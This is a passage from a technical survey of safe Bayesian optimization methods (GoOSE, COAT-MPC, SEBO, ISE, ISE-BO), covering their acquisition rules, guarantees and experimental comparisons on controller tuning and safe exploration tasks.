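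4. It updates the GP and both sets. If the proposal is now certified, the search tries it. If the proposal has dropped out of the optimistic set, the optimizer makes a new one. Otherwise GoOSE returns to step 1.

GoOSE also updates the safe set more thoroughly than an earlier algorithm by the same researchers. Suppose m points lie in a chain and the lower bound at each is high enough to certify the next. The earlier algorithm applies the safety test once per round, so it needs m − 1 rounds to certify the chain. GoOSE repeats the test within a round, so it needs only one round.

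### The seven-point example again

With ε = 0.1, point 5 is in the optimistic set because the upper bound on safety at point 4 gives 1.2 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.1. Point 0 is also in the set because the upper bound at point 1 gives 1.3 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.2. GP-UCB proposes point 5, which has the highest upper bound on the objective, 2.4.

If the heuristic ranks targets by their distance from the proposal, point 5 itself comes first. Point 4 is the only safe point that could certify point 5, so GoOSE measures point 4. A lower bound of 1.0 at point 4 would certify point 5.

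SafeOpt would have tried point 1, which can only help certify point 0 as safe. GoOSE would try point 1 only if the optimizer proposed point 0, and GP-UCB won't do that because point 0 is already known to be worse than point 3. If each trial is precise, GoOSE tries point 4 and then point 5, which is the best reachable point. Its cumulative regret is 1.1, compared with at least 2.6 for SafeOpt's three trials. Changing the unit of safety wouldn't affect the order of GoOSE's trials as long as the user also converts L and ε, because GoOSE never compares a safety width with an objective width.

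With noisy measurements, GoOSE stays at point 4 until either the lower bound there reaches 1.0, which certifies point 5, or the upper bound falls below 1.1, which removes point 5 from the optimistic set. One of these must happen by the time the interval is 0.1 wide, because a lower bound below 1.0 then implies an upper bound below 1.1. Under the assumptions used for StageOpt's tolerance rule, reaching that width takes at most about 16 trials. Without the tolerance, GoOSE could stay at point 4 indefinitely if the true safety value there were exactly 1.0.

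### The guarantee

GoOSE's sample bound t* comes from SafeOpt's formula, with the number of reachable points N in place of N + 1:

t* / (β²γ) ≥ CN / ε².

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe. They also proved that, after at most t* safety measurements, the safe set contains every point reachable with tolerance ε and the optimistic set contains no points outside it. GoOSE makes all these measurements only if the optimizer's proposals require them.

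The theorem holds for any heuristic. GoOSE never expands from a point whose safety interval is narrower than ε, and each point needs only a limited number of measurements to reach that width, so the total is limited whatever the order. A bad heuristic can waste trials, but it can't make the search unsafe or prevent it from finishing. If the heuristic gives every target the same score, GoOSE measures the safe point with the widest safety interval among those that could certify any target. Its expansion then follows the researchers' 2016 full-exploration scheme, which StageOpt's first stage also uses to choose its trials.

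A corollary applies to optimizers whose proposals depend only on the results so far, with no randomness. For any such optimizer, there is a set S, at least as large as the reachable set with tolerance ε and no larger than the one with ε = 0, such that the optimizer's successful proposals are the same as if it had known S from the start. This holds for GP-UCB because a point with the highest upper bound in the whole optimistic set also has the highest upper bound in S if it turns out to be in S.

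The optimizer therefore keeps its own regret guarantee on S. If B is the largest possible loss in one trial, the expanding trials add at most B·t* to the cumulative regret. The bound for SGP-UCB has a similar exploration term, but SGP-UCB incurs all of that regret before it starts to optimize.

Neither result proves that GoOSE needs fewer trials than SafeOpt or StageOpt, so evidence that it does has to come from experiments. In the worst case, the optimizer proposes one uncertain point after another until GoOSE has explored everything.

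### Tests on random functions

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on functions drawn from a GP. They used 40 functions of one variable, with 200 candidate points, and 10 functions of two variables, on a 25 by 25 grid. All the methods used β = 3 and certified points with the GP's own bounds instead of a Lipschitz constant, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the versions they tested.

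GoOSE's average regret fell faster than either rival's, and the difference was clearer when there were two settings to tune. The researchers explain that a two-dimensional safe set has a longer boundary, so full exploration uses more trials on boundary points that don't help find the optimum.

The design of the test favoured GoOSE in two ways. The objective was also the safety function, so points near the safety threshold were necessarily poor, and every trial that expanded the safe set there had a large regret. The score was the average regret over all trials, so each visit to the boundary counted against SafeOpt and StageOpt. Simple regret might have shown a smaller gap. The comparison also left out Safe-UCB, which does fairly well when the objective is also the safety function.

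### Finding a safe path to a known goal

The same paper tested GoOSE on maps where an agent must find a safe path to a fixed destination. No optimizer is needed, because the destination serves as the proposal. The baselines were SMDP, the 2016 full-exploration scheme, which doesn't use the goal, and SEO, which Wachi, Sui and colleagues published in 2018. SEO plans an efficient route for the agent while it explores, but doesn't guarantee finding a path if one exists.

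The heuristic for these tests estimated the cost of a path from the start to the goal through each target. The part before the target could cross only certified ground, while the part after it could cross any optimistically safe ground. The heuristic gave the second part extra weight so that GoOSE would tend to choose targets near the goal and find some path early.

On 800 artificial grid worlds, with sides of 20 to 90 tiles, SMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find its first path. The researchers then simulated a rover on real Martian terrain from 16 locations, with four pairs of start and destination at each. The rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25. The table gives each method's result as a percentage of SMDP's.

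| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of travel while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but it travelled about 18 times as far as SEO. Driving a rover may well take more time or energy than measuring a slope, in which case SEO would be the better choice. Turchetta and colleagues suggest lowering the priority of targets far from the agent's current position, but they didn't test this. Travel distance matters less when tuning a controller, since a large change to a gain usually takes no more effort than a small one.

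These results are good evidence that directing expansion toward a known goal saves measurements. They don't show what happens when the goal is wrong, as an optimizer's proposal can be.

The tests also assumed that every move succeeds. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that made its intended move only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. A version of GoOSE that ignored this randomness reached the goal in 35% of 80 runs and entered an unsafe state in the rest. Their method extends GoOSE by certifying a target only if every place where the robot might end up is safe and has a way back. It reached the goal in all 80 runs without entering an unsafe state.

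That extra requirement can leave the search with no targets. Shinde and colleagues ran 425 trials per method in a version with continuous positions. Their method reached the goal in 70% of trials and was unsafe in 7%. When the algorithm could lower β by 1% each time it ran out of targets, down to a minimum of 1.45, it reached the goal in 88% of trials and was unsafe in 10%.

### When the proposal is a poor one

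GP-UCB favours points where the model's uncertainty is high, and these are often far from the safe seed. Suppose that the line in the seven-point example continues to point 14, that the true safety value is 1.1 at every point from 4 to 13, and that point 14 has the highest upper bound on the objective. If each of those ten points needs six trials to certify its neighbour, as point 4 did earlier, GoOSE makes 60 expanding trials before it can try point 14. That is twice the budget of the first quadrotor experiment. The objective at point 14 may then turn out to be 1.0, which is worse than at point 3.

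GoOSE could also end the detour without trying the proposed point. If the true safety value at point 13 were 0.9 instead of 1.1, GoOSE would rule out point 14 after about 55 trials.

Expanding toward a proposed point may still be useful, because it certifies the points in between. In this example it certifies point 5, where the objective is 2.0. But the original algorithm measures only safety while it expands, and it keeps the same proposal until it has certified that point or ruled it out, so the optimizer would get no data on point 5 until the algorithm had finished with point 14. When every trial measures both the objective and safety, as on most machines, it makes sense to update the optimizer and let it revise its proposal after each trial.

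How often this happens depends on what the model predicts beyond the safe set. If the objective's GP has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then with β = 3 every point far from the data has an upper bound of about 3. If the best certified point has a value of 2, GP-UCB ranks all of those distant points above it, and GoOSE explores nearly as much as SafeOpt. The saving is large only when the upper bound is already low across most of the uncertified region, as it is at point 0. The user can make the optimizer explore less by choosing a smaller β for the objective. This doesn't affect the safety guarantee, which depends only on the β for the safety function, but the optimizer's regret guarantee may no longer hold.

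The heuristic matters because a poor choice can waste trials. If the safe region is shaped like a horseshoe, with the safe seed in one arm and the proposal in the other, a heuristic based on straight-line distance gives the highest priority to targets in the unsafe gap between the arms. GoOSE would then test the edge facing the gap before moving around the bend. If that edge has 20 points and each takes up to 16 trials, the heuristic could waste up to 320 trials.

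Turchetta and colleagues recommend a heuristic that should handle this case better. It links neighbouring points in a network and ranks each target by the lowest-weight path from there to the proposal within the optimistic set. As measurements rule out parts of the gap, this path moves around the bend. The user sets the weight of each link. Links can have low weights when a point is informative about the proposal, or when two points are close together, so that one can easily certify the other. The optimization tests gave every link the same weight. The paper didn't compare heuristics on the same problem, so it is unclear how much a poor one harms performance in practice.

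### Choosing a new goal after every trial

Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC*, use a simpler rule that also avoids staying committed to an outdated proposal. Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by repeatedly planning a few steps ahead to minimize a cost function. Their algorithm, COAT-MPC, tunes the weights in that cost function and treats performance as both the objective and the safety function.

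After every trial, COAT-MPC picks as its goal the point with the highest upper bound in the optimistic set. If the goal is uncertified, the next trial goes to the closest safe point whose interval is at least ε wide. If the goal is certified but still uncertain, the next trial goes to the goal itself. The search stops when the goal is certified and its interval is narrower than ε.

The rule doesn't check whether the closest safe point could certify anything, so it has the same weakness as straight-line distance in the horseshoe, but it needs no separate heuristic or list of expanders.

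Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues criticize GoOSE's sample bound because it contains N, which grows as the user makes the grid finer. They prove a bound without it, based on an analysis from *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*. The argument is short. As in the proof for SafeOpt, the squared widths at the chosen points add up to at most Cβ²γ. Every trial before the search stops is at a point at least ε wide, so n trials contribute at least nε². Therefore

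n ≤ Cβ²γ / ε².

With the illustrative values used earlier for SafeOpt's bound, the published GoOSE bound is about 25,600 trials and the new one about 4,500. The difference would be far greater on a grid with thousands of safe points. But GoOSE also makes expanding trials only at points whose confidence intervals are wider than ε, so the same argument limits the number of those trials. The improvement comes from a better proof and doesn't show that COAT-MPC is more efficient.

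The researchers tuned two weights for a 1:28 scale racing car, choosing from 10,000 candidate pairs. A pair counted as unsafe if the lap took too long compared with the starting lap, so crashing or stopping also counted as unsafe. The table shows averages over five simulated searches and three with the real car.

| Rule | Violations (simulation) | Best lap (s) | Trials | Violations (car) | Best lap (s) | Trials |
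|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAT-MPC | 0 | 4.68 | 28 | 0.33 | 6.49 | 21.7 |
| SafeOpt | 1.8 | 4.71 | 70 | 5.33 | 6.52 | 70 |
| GP-UCB, ignoring safety | 5.2 | 4.68 | 70 | 7.0 | 6.82 | 70 |

SafeOpt's best lap was only 0.03 seconds slower than COAT-MPC's in both settings, so aiming at a goal hardly changed the final result and mainly reduced the number of slow laps along the way. The trial counts make the difference look larger than it is, because COAT-MPC stopped by its own criterion while the other rules used the whole budget. SafeOpt could also have stopped once its intervals were narrow enough.

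COAT-MPC had the lowest cumulative regret on the real car, where few weights were acceptable. In simulation, most weights were acceptable, and the other methods had slightly lower cumulative regret than COAT-MPC over the first 30 trials.

### Tuning a rotary drive

*Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (König, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) adapts GoOSE to an industrial rotary drive, a motor that turns an axis to precise angles. The method tunes three controller settings to minimize the average position error while limiting vibration and the largest position error. The controller must also adapt while the machine is running, because loads change and parts wear out.

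The original GoOSE has been considered unsuitable for tuning a machine. It requires a Lipschitz constant, which is unknown, and a fine grid. It also needs a lot of computation to find the optimistic set, meaning the points that might still prove safe, and it assumes that the machine doesn't change.

Their version certifies settings with the GP's own bounds. To judge whether a safe setting could certify another, it replaces L with the slope of the GP's mean at that setting. A particle swarm searches for the proposal. The particles can leave the safe set only for points that one more expansion might certify, so the algorithm never has to compute the whole optimistic set. If the proposal is not yet certified, the algorithm first measures the nearest useful boundary point. An extra input to the GP describes the operating conditions, such as the load. The search stops when the proposal's lowest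 plausible cost is close to the lowest cost already measured.

Allowing proposals only one expansion step away prevents the search from using 60 trials to pursue a distant point, but also from targeting a good region behind a mediocre one. This may be one reason why GoOSE ended with a larger error than continuous SafeOpt in Zagorowska and colleagues' test on a positioning stage, although they didn't examine this possibility.

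König and colleagues first simulated the drive and compared GoOSE with constrained Bayesian optimization, which may break limits during the search. Both methods reached the same lowest error, 1.25 thousandths of a degree, which matched an exhaustive search of 550 settings. GoOSE took about twice as many trials to get there, a median of 35.5 compared with 18, but none of its trials broke a limit, while five of the constrained method's 18 did.

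On the real drive, the researchers set one other controller gain to a new value every 50 trials and gave that value to the algorithm. The search had not met its stopping criterion after the first 50 trials. At the fifth and last value, it met the criterion after only 16 trials, because the GP could reuse what it had learned at earlier values. In a second test, they wrapped elastic bands around the axis to increase friction. The position error rose, then returned to nearly its normal level within 10 trials. When they removed the bands, the controller adapted almost immediately, and no limit was broken in either test.

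In simulation, the algorithm needed operating conditions as an input to stay safe. Without that input, it certified aggressive settings under a heavy load and then used them after the load became lighter, when they caused dangerous vibration. The hardware tests show that a goal-directed search can safely tune a real machine as its conditions change. They didn't compare it with SafeOpt or StageOpt, so they don't show how many trials it saved.

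A later version, in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024), also runs for as long as the machine does. It deletes the oldest measurement when the data reach a set limit, so that GP updates don't keep getting slower. Before each particle search, it checks which of its earlier solutions are safe for the current task and starts from those. If none are, it starts from the original safe seed.

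### Projecting an unsafe point onto the boundary

Chan, Paulson and Mesbah (2023), in *Safe Explorative Bayesian Optimization*, found another way to turn a promising but uncertified point into a safe trial. Their method, SEBO, normally optimizes inside the safe set. For an objective to be maximized, and with one safety function, it tries the point with the largest

u_f(x) + τ ln l_g(x).

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the lower bound on safety approaches 0, which keeps the search inside the certified region. The constant τ sets how strongly the logarithm pushes the search away from the boundary.

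SEBO starts exploring only when the objective's standard deviation at the chosen point is below a tolerance, meaning another trial there would reveal little. It then replaces l_g with u_g in the formula and solves the problem again. The solution is a point that looks good and might be safe. SEBO projects this point onto the safe set by finding the closest certified point, which normally lies on the boundary. Finally, it searches the boundary within a small radius of that certified point and tries the spot where safety is most uncertain.

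In the seven-point example, SEBO would stay at point 3 until it had a good estimate of the objective there. If point 5 then had the best relaxed score, the closest safe point would be point 4, which is also GoOSE's choice. Unlike StageOpt, which expands the safe set first, SEBO exhausts its current safe set before expanding it. This suits a search with few trials and a decent starting region, but it delays finding anything outside that region.

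Chan and colleagues considered choosing trials by the expected growth in the volume of the safe set. They rejected this because it takes a lot of computation and gives equal weight to all growth, even in directions that don't improve the objective.

Projection has no equivalent of GoOSE's test for ruling out a proposal. Suppose a promising point lies far beyond a stretch of boundary where the true safety function falls below the threshold. Trials at the boundary barely affect the model at the distant point, so the upper bound on safety there stays high. SEBO can select the same point again, project it onto the same stretch and repeat the trial without making progress. The researchers prove that SEBO's exploratory trials are safe if the confidence intervals are correct, but they don't prove that it finds the best reachable point.

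SEBO was tested on a simulated medical treatment in which a jet of cold plasma warms the skin. The aim was to deliver a set dose of heat within two minutes without the skin exceeding 45°C. SEBO adjusted five parameters of the controller over 30 treatments. Compared with the same method without projection, it explored more widely and ended with a larger safe set, and none of its treatments were unsafe. The method without projection stayed near its starting point and still appeared to exceed the limit twice. A search that directly tried the relaxed solutions exceeded it several times.

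The result supports using projection to escape a small starting region, but the paper shows only one search per method. The researchers deliberately chose a poor β, which made the confidence interval extend only about 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Even if the GP is right, an interval that narrow contains the true value at a given point only about 31% of the time, so SEBO's lack of safety violations in 30 treatments may have been luck.

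## Can a rule seek information about safety directly?

GoOSE identifies which uncertified point matters but, like SafeOpt and StageOpt, still uses width to choose among the safe points that might help. Width measures the model's uncertainty about g at the point tried, but an expanding trial is meant to find out whether some other point is safe. The value of g at a safe point can be very uncertain, and yet a trial there can provide almost no information about neighbouring points.

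Bottero and colleagues introduced information-theoretic safe exploration (ISE) in 2022. ISE scores each possible trial by how much it would reveal, on average, about whether another point is safe, rather than by width, and picks the trial with the highest score.

### When width is the right measure

Choosing points by width suits a different task, that of building an accurate model of the whole safe region. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) wanted to model machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines from a limited number of measurements, without entering dangerous regions. They explored by differential entropy, a measure of uncertainty that grows with the GP's standard deviation, so their search went to points where the model was most uncertain.

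*Transductive Active Learning* gives two conditions under which the most informative point to try is the one where the uncertainty σ(x) is largest. The noise variance s² must be constant, and the goal must be to learn the function's value at every point the search is allowed to try.

Expanding the safe set only requires learning whether g is above or below the threshold at points outside the set. The exact value of g deep inside the set makes no difference. Bottero and colleagues therefore describe uncertainty about the safety function as a proxy for uncertainty about which points are safe. Considering only expanders improves the proxy by excluding points that couldn't certify any new point as safe, but the choice among the remaining points still depends on the width of their confidence intervals.

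### Deriving the ISE score

Take any point z, inside or outside the safe set. ISE represents its safety by an indicator that equals 1 if g(z) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The GP gives the probability that z is unsafe:

p(z) = Φ(−m), with m = μ(z)/σ(z).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and m is the number of standard deviations by which the mean at z exceeds the threshold. The entropy of the indicator measures the uncertainty about whether z is safe:

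H(z) = −p(z) ln p(z) − (1 − p(z)) ln(1 − p(z)).

The entropy is highest, at ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), when the mean is exactly at the threshold. It falls to about 0.44 when the mean is one standard deviation above or below the threshold, and to about 0.11 at two.

ISE needs the entropy that would remain after a trial at x. Nobody knows the result of the trial in advance, so the calculation has to average over all possible results. With the exact entropy, that average has no closed formula. Bottero and colleagues replaced the entropy with a very similar curve:

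Ĥ(z) = ln 2 · exp(−c₁m²), with c₁ = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.459.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, had already used this curve to choose which examples a classifier should learn from. They found that the curve's error stays below 0.3% of the maximum entropy.

A trial at x changes the model at z in two ways. Let ρ be the correlation between the model's errors at x and z. The trial removes a share r² of the variance at z, where

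r² = ρ²σ²(x) / (σ²(x) + s²).

The standard deviation at z therefore falls from σ(z) to σ(z)√(1 − r²), whatever the result of the trial. The mean at z also moves, by a random amount with standard deviation rσ(z). Averaging the exponential curve over these possible movements gives an exact formula for the expected entropy after the trial:

ln 2 · √((1 − r²)/(1 + c₂r²)) · exp(−c₁m²/(1 + c₂r²)), with c₂ = 2c₁ − 1 ≈ −0.082.

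The information gain I(x, z) is Ĥ(z) minus this expected entropy. This is the approximate mutual information between the measurement at x and the safety of z. The acquisition rule is then

xₜ = the point x in the safe set with the largest value of max I(x, z) over all z.

ISE searches for x only inside the safe set, but z can be anywhere. The best z usually lies outside, where the model's predictions about safety are least certain. ISE doesn't use a list of expanders or a Lipschitz constant. It also doesn't need a grid, because the formula works for any pair of points in a continuous range.

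### Five trials with the same width

The standard deviation at the safe point x is 1 in all five made-up trials below, so a width rule gives them the same score.

| Correlation between x and z | Noise variance at x | Mean at z, in standard deviations from the threshold | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.24 |
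| 0.9 | 0.01 | −3 | 0.007 |

In the second row, r² is 0.81/1.01, or about 0.80. The square root in the formula is then 0.46, so the gain is 0.69 × (1 − 0.46) = 0.37. With a correlation of 0.5, the trial removes only about a quarter of the variance at z, and the gain falls to 0.09. In the third row, the noise is as large as the model's uncertainty, so a single measurement gives much less information about whether z is safe. In the last row, the model is already almost certain that z is unsafe, so even a very informative trial adds little.

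The two rules can also rank points in opposite orders. If the point in the second row had a standard deviation of 0.5, its interval would be half as wide as that of the point in the first row, but its gain would be 0.36, four times as large.

The GP-based expander test, which assumes a noise-free measurement at x, already accounts for some of this. When the mean at z is at the threshold, a safe point passes only if its correlation with z is at least 0.71. If z is the only uncertified point nearby, the test rejects the first trial in the table and accepts the second. But it also accepts the third, because it ignores noise. Width is then the only basis for choosing between the second and third trials, and their widths are equal.

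The test also has a sharp cutoff. In the earlier example, it excluded both of the safe points whose correlation with an uncertified neighbour was 0.2. ISE gives a noise-free trial at either point a low gain, about 0.0065 nats, but can still select these points once the better options are used up.

### What the 2022 theorem proves

The safety of ISE's trials comes from the safe set, as with the other rules. The theorem in the 2022 paper is about exploration. It assumes that the safe set stops gaining points after some trial, and that the GP's mean inside the set stays between −M and M. For any ε > 0, the variance at every point in the safe set then falls to ε or below after a finite number of further trials. (Here ε limits the variance, not the width of the interval.)

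The proof considers what a trial at x reveals about the safety of x itself, which is possible because z can be any point. If the variance at x is η, that gain is at least

b(η) = ln 2 · exp(−c₁M²/η) · (1 − √(s²/(2c₁η + s²))).

This is positive for every η above 0. ISE always picks the largest gain available, so the gain of its chosen trial can't be smaller than b(η) for any point in the safe set. The gain at the chosen point is also limited by the variance there, and the total information from all trials is limited by γ, as in the proof for SafeOpt. The gains must therefore shrink towards 0 as trials accumulate, which is possible only if the variance also shrinks everywhere in the set. The number of extra trials needed is the smallest N for which

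b⁻¹(Cγ/N) ≤ ε, with C = ln 2 / (s² ln(1 + 1/s²)).

This guarantee is even less useful for planning than SafeOpt's. With a noise variance of 0.01, M = 1 and ε = 0.05, N is more than 360,000 even if γ is only 1. N is this large because of the exponential in b(η), which arises because the model already gives points well above the threshold a high probability of being safe, so another trial there adds almost no information about their safety.

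The theorem shows that ISE won't forever ignore an uncertain part of the safe set that could lead to further expansion. It doesn't show that the safe set ever stops growing, or that it contains every reachable point when it does. Full expansion is hard to prove for the same reason as with the GP-based expander test. Bottero and colleagues left a result like SafeOpt's to future work, then proved one for finitely many candidate points in a later paper.

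There is also no proof that ISE needs fewer trials than a width rule. Maximizing the information from each trial seems a good way to save trials, but whether it does has to be tested empirically.

### Tests with the same noise everywhere

In the comparison on 100 random functions described earlier, Bottero and colleagues found no value of L at which StageOpt's expansion rule beat ISE, while the GP-based expander test did about as well as ISE. Much of ISE's practical advantage over StageOpt therefore comes from not having to choose L, which could be chosen badly.

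The calculations above suggest why the GP-based test performed about as well as ISE. When the function is smooth and the noise is the same everywhere, the points that pass the GP test are strongly correlated with uncertified neighbours, and ISE would mostly favour these points too. Choosing the one with the widest confidence interval is therefore a reasonable way to pick an informative trial. The random functions were also drawn from a GP, which helps any rule that uses the GP to extrapolate, as both of these do.

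Control problems gave a similar picture. In a simulated cart-pole task, where a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, the methods were again comparable. The researchers also used ISE to explore two gains of a controller for an inverted pendulum, in a test described in their 2024 paper. The control signal was

u = x₁ · angle + x₂ · angular velocity,

and a pair of gains was safe if the pendulum's angular velocity stayed below 0.5 radians per second. The trials shown in the paper were at the boundary of the safe set, although ISE has no rule that sends it there, and the search eventually certified the whole true safe region. This shows that the score can produce sensible exploration without a list of expanders. There was no rival method in the pendulum test, so it doesn't show that ISE got there sooner.

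For tests like these, an engineer who already uses the GP-based expander test would have little reason to switch for sample efficiency alone.

### When some settings are noisier than others

ISE's score includes the noise variance s², and the formula still works if s² differs from one setting to another. The selection rules in SafeOpt and StageOpt don't account for how noisy the next measurement will be. This can matter a great deal in a tuning problem, because an aggressive controller may give very different results from one trial to the next, while a gentle one gives nearly the same result every time.

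Bottero and colleagues tested the effect on functions of 9 and 10 settings, with a noise variance of 0.05 in one part of the range and 0.5 in another. ISE did better than the width-based rules over 70 runs. ISE searched for each trial point along a random line, as in LineBO, to keep the search manageable.

The formula shows how noise changes the choice. Suppose two safe points each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with an uncertified point at the threshold. A trial gains 0.35 nats at the point with noise variance 0.05, and 0.21 nats at the point with noise variance 0.5. ISE therefore picks the quieter point, while a width rule ranks them equally. After one trial at each, the posterior variance is about 0.05 at the quiet point and 0.33 at the noisy one, so the width rule selects the noisy point again. Reaching a given interval width takes about ten times as many trials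 at the noisy point as at the quiet one.

Bottero and colleagues report a slightly different pattern in later tests with 4 and 6 settings, which used ISE as part of a complete optimizer. The width rules sampled the quiet and noisy halves about equally often, which kept them closer to the starting point. New uncertain points keep appearing wherever the safe set grows, so the width rules don't sample only noisy ones. Under both patterns, though, many trials still go to noisy points, where each measurement is less informative.

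The later tests also favoured ISE because the function had two equally high peaks, one in the quiet half and one in the noisy half. A search that neglected the noisy half could still find the maximum. If the only good region had been on the noisy side, ISE's preference for quiet points could have delayed finding it. The experiments also changed the number of settings and the noise together. The comparable results with even noise make noise the likelier explanation for ISE's advantage, but they come mainly from problems with few settings, so they don't rule out the number of settings.

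Houlsby and colleagues describe a more serious version of the noise problem in ordinary active learning, where a program chooses which examples to learn from. A rule that picks the example with the least predictable outcome can keep returning to noisy regions, because it doesn't distinguish the model's uncertainty from randomness in the outcomes. Safe optimization avoids the worst of this because its intervals describe g rather than the next noisy reading, so they narrow as measurements accumulate, though more slowly where the noise is high.

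ISE can use differences in noise only if the user provides the noise variance for every setting or estimates it from repeated trials. A method can include uneven noise in its confidence intervals without accounting for it when choosing trials. The method of Tokmak and colleagues simulates many draws from the noise distribution before each update and takes the largest as a bound on the noise. β grows with the square root of the sum of the squares of these bounds over all trials so far, so a very noisy trial raises β for every setting. The algorithm still picks the expander or potential maximizer with the widest confidence interval, even if a less noisy trial would be more useful.

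### The cost of searching over pairs

For each trial, ISE has to find the best pair of points x and z. With d settings to tune, it must optimize over 2d numbers, or 20 for a ten-setting problem. The score is quick to compute for a single pair, but it can have many local peaks, and a solver may stop at the wrong one. A poor pair can waste the trial but doesn't make it unsafe, because x still comes from the safe set. The theorem, however, assumes that the search always finds the best pair.

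Restricting each search to a random line makes the problem manageable, but each search then considers only a small part of the range. With two settings, the full search is over four numbers, which is much easier, so the difficulty matters mainly for high-dimensional problems, where avoiding a grid is most valuable.

ISE also scores a trial by what it would reveal about a single point z. It therefore prefers a trial that would reveal 0.31 nats about one point and nothing about the rest to one that would reveal 0.30 nats about each of 50 points. Bottero and colleagues considered averaging the gain over all z, but the integral has no closed-form solution. They argue that the best pair of trial and z will usually have a high average gain as well, because the functions are smooth. This is plausible when the kernel links each point to a wide neighbourhood, but less convincing when the length scale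 is short or the safe region has narrow corners.

The score also covers only the next trial, so a mediocre trial doesn't score higher when it would make a much more informative one possible later.

### Information that doesn't expand the safe set

In ISE, finding out that a point is unsafe counts as much as finding out that it is safe, because either result reduces the entropy. Only a finding that the point is safe adds it to the safe set. Knowing where the unsafe region starts prevents wasted trials later, but ISE can spend a long time on points that will never be certified.

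This is most noticeable at the edge of the reachable region. Suppose that g is exactly 0 at z and that the model's mean there stays at 0. With a noise variance of 0.01, after 20 trials at a safe point almost perfectly correlated with z, the next trial there still yields about 0.015 nats. A point inside the safe set whose mean is three standard deviations above the threshold has only about 0.011 nats of entropy left. ISE therefore prefers a 21st trial at the edge to a first trial that might remove all doubt about the interior point. Avoiding the interior makes sense for expansion, but the 21st trial at the edge may be no more useful than a trial in the interior.

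The score doesn't depend on β either. β decides which points are in the safe set, while the entropy depends only on how many standard deviations the mean is from the threshold. With β = 3, a point whose mean is 2.5 standard deviations above the threshold isn't certified yet, and a small improvement might be enough to certify it. But its remaining entropy is only 0.04 nats, so ISE gives more weight to points that are equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This conflict is often mild in practice, because a trial that is informative about a distant point tends to be informative about nearer ones too.

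ISE also doesn't use the objective. In the seven-point example, suppose the GP's safety mean is at the threshold at points 0 and 5, and points 1 and 4 are equally informative about their uncertified neighbours. ISE would rank points 1 and 4 equally, although the objective is at most 0.8 at point 0 and could be as high as 2.4 at point 5. *Transductive Active Learning* calls this kind of expansion undirected. ISE could replace the widest-expander rule in StageOpt's first stage and remove the need for L there, but the search would still certify regions that can't contain the optimum.

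## How can learning about safety and learning about the optimum be put on one scale?

ISE expands the safe set without using the objective, so it can't find the best setting by itself. Bottero and colleagues therefore combined it with a score for optimizing. Their algorithm, ISE-BO, measures both scores in nats and tries the safe point with the highest score of either kind. SafeOpt also ranks expanding and optimizing trials together, but it uses interval width, so the choice of units can change the order.

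### Information about the best value

The score for optimizing is max-value entropy search (MES), which Zi Wang and Stefanie Jegelka introduced in 2017 for ordinary Bayesian optimization. MES scores a point by how much a trial there would reveal about the highest value of the objective in the current safe set. This takes less computation than scoring the point by how much the trial would reveal about where that value occurs.

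Before a trial, the GP gives f(x) a normal distribution. If we knew v, we could rule out every value of f(x) above v, and the distribution would lose its upper tail. The entropy falls by

θφ(θ) / (2Φ(θ)) − ln Φ(θ), with θ = (v − μ(x)) / σ(x),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. θ is the number of standard deviations by which v exceeds the mean at x. The gain is 0.69 nats when θ is 0, 0.32 when it is 1, 0.08 when it is 2 and 0.008 when it is 3. Nobody knows v, so MES averages the gain over several plausible values that it draws from the GP. Wang and Jegelka proved that a single well-chosen value is enough to make the regret vanish with high probability.

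In the seven-point example with β = 2, the objective has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.15 at point 3, and mean 1.25 and standard deviation 0.175 at point 2. If v is 1.6, the gain is 0.43 nats at point 3, 0.08 at point 2, and nearly 0 at points 1 and 4. MES confined to the safe set therefore ignores point 4, as Safe-UCB did.

Bottero and colleagues plot an example of this. The best point inside the safe set was probably near its left edge, so the restricted MES kept sampling there. The true optimum lay beyond the right edge, but the objective at that edge was clearly lower, so MES assigned no value to sampling there.

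### The combined rule

ISE-BO tries

xₜ = the point x in the safe set with the largest value of max(ISE(x), MES(x)).

In the seven-point example, suppose the GP's safety mean is at the threshold at points 0 and 5, each edge point has a correlation of 0.9 with its uncertified neighbour, and the noise standard deviation is 0.1. The ISE score is then 0.32 nats at point 1 and 0.30 at point 4. ISE-BO starts with point 3, whose MES score of 0.43 is higher than both.

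If that trial is precise and reveals little about neighbouring points, v is probably now close to 1.5. The best remaining MES score is about 0.19, at point 2, so ISE-BO switches to expanding. It tries point 1 and then point 4, which certifies point 5. The trial at point 1 is still wasted, because the ISE score doesn't account for point 0 being unable to be the best.

The balance between expanding and optimizing changes without a preset schedule. When the safe set is small, its edge may be both the most likely place for the optimum and the best place to learn about safety, so both scores can peak there. Once measurements show that the optimum is probably elsewhere, MES drops to almost 0 at the edge while ISE stays high. In one plotted run, the first and ninth trials helped expand the safe set, and the second and tenth gave information about the current best value.

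Taking the larger score ignores the smaller one, so a trial that would yield 0.30 nats about safety and 0.30 about the optimum ranks below one that would yield 0.31 about safety and nothing about the optimum. SafeOpt has the same weakness because it uses only the widest interval at each point.

### What a common unit fixes

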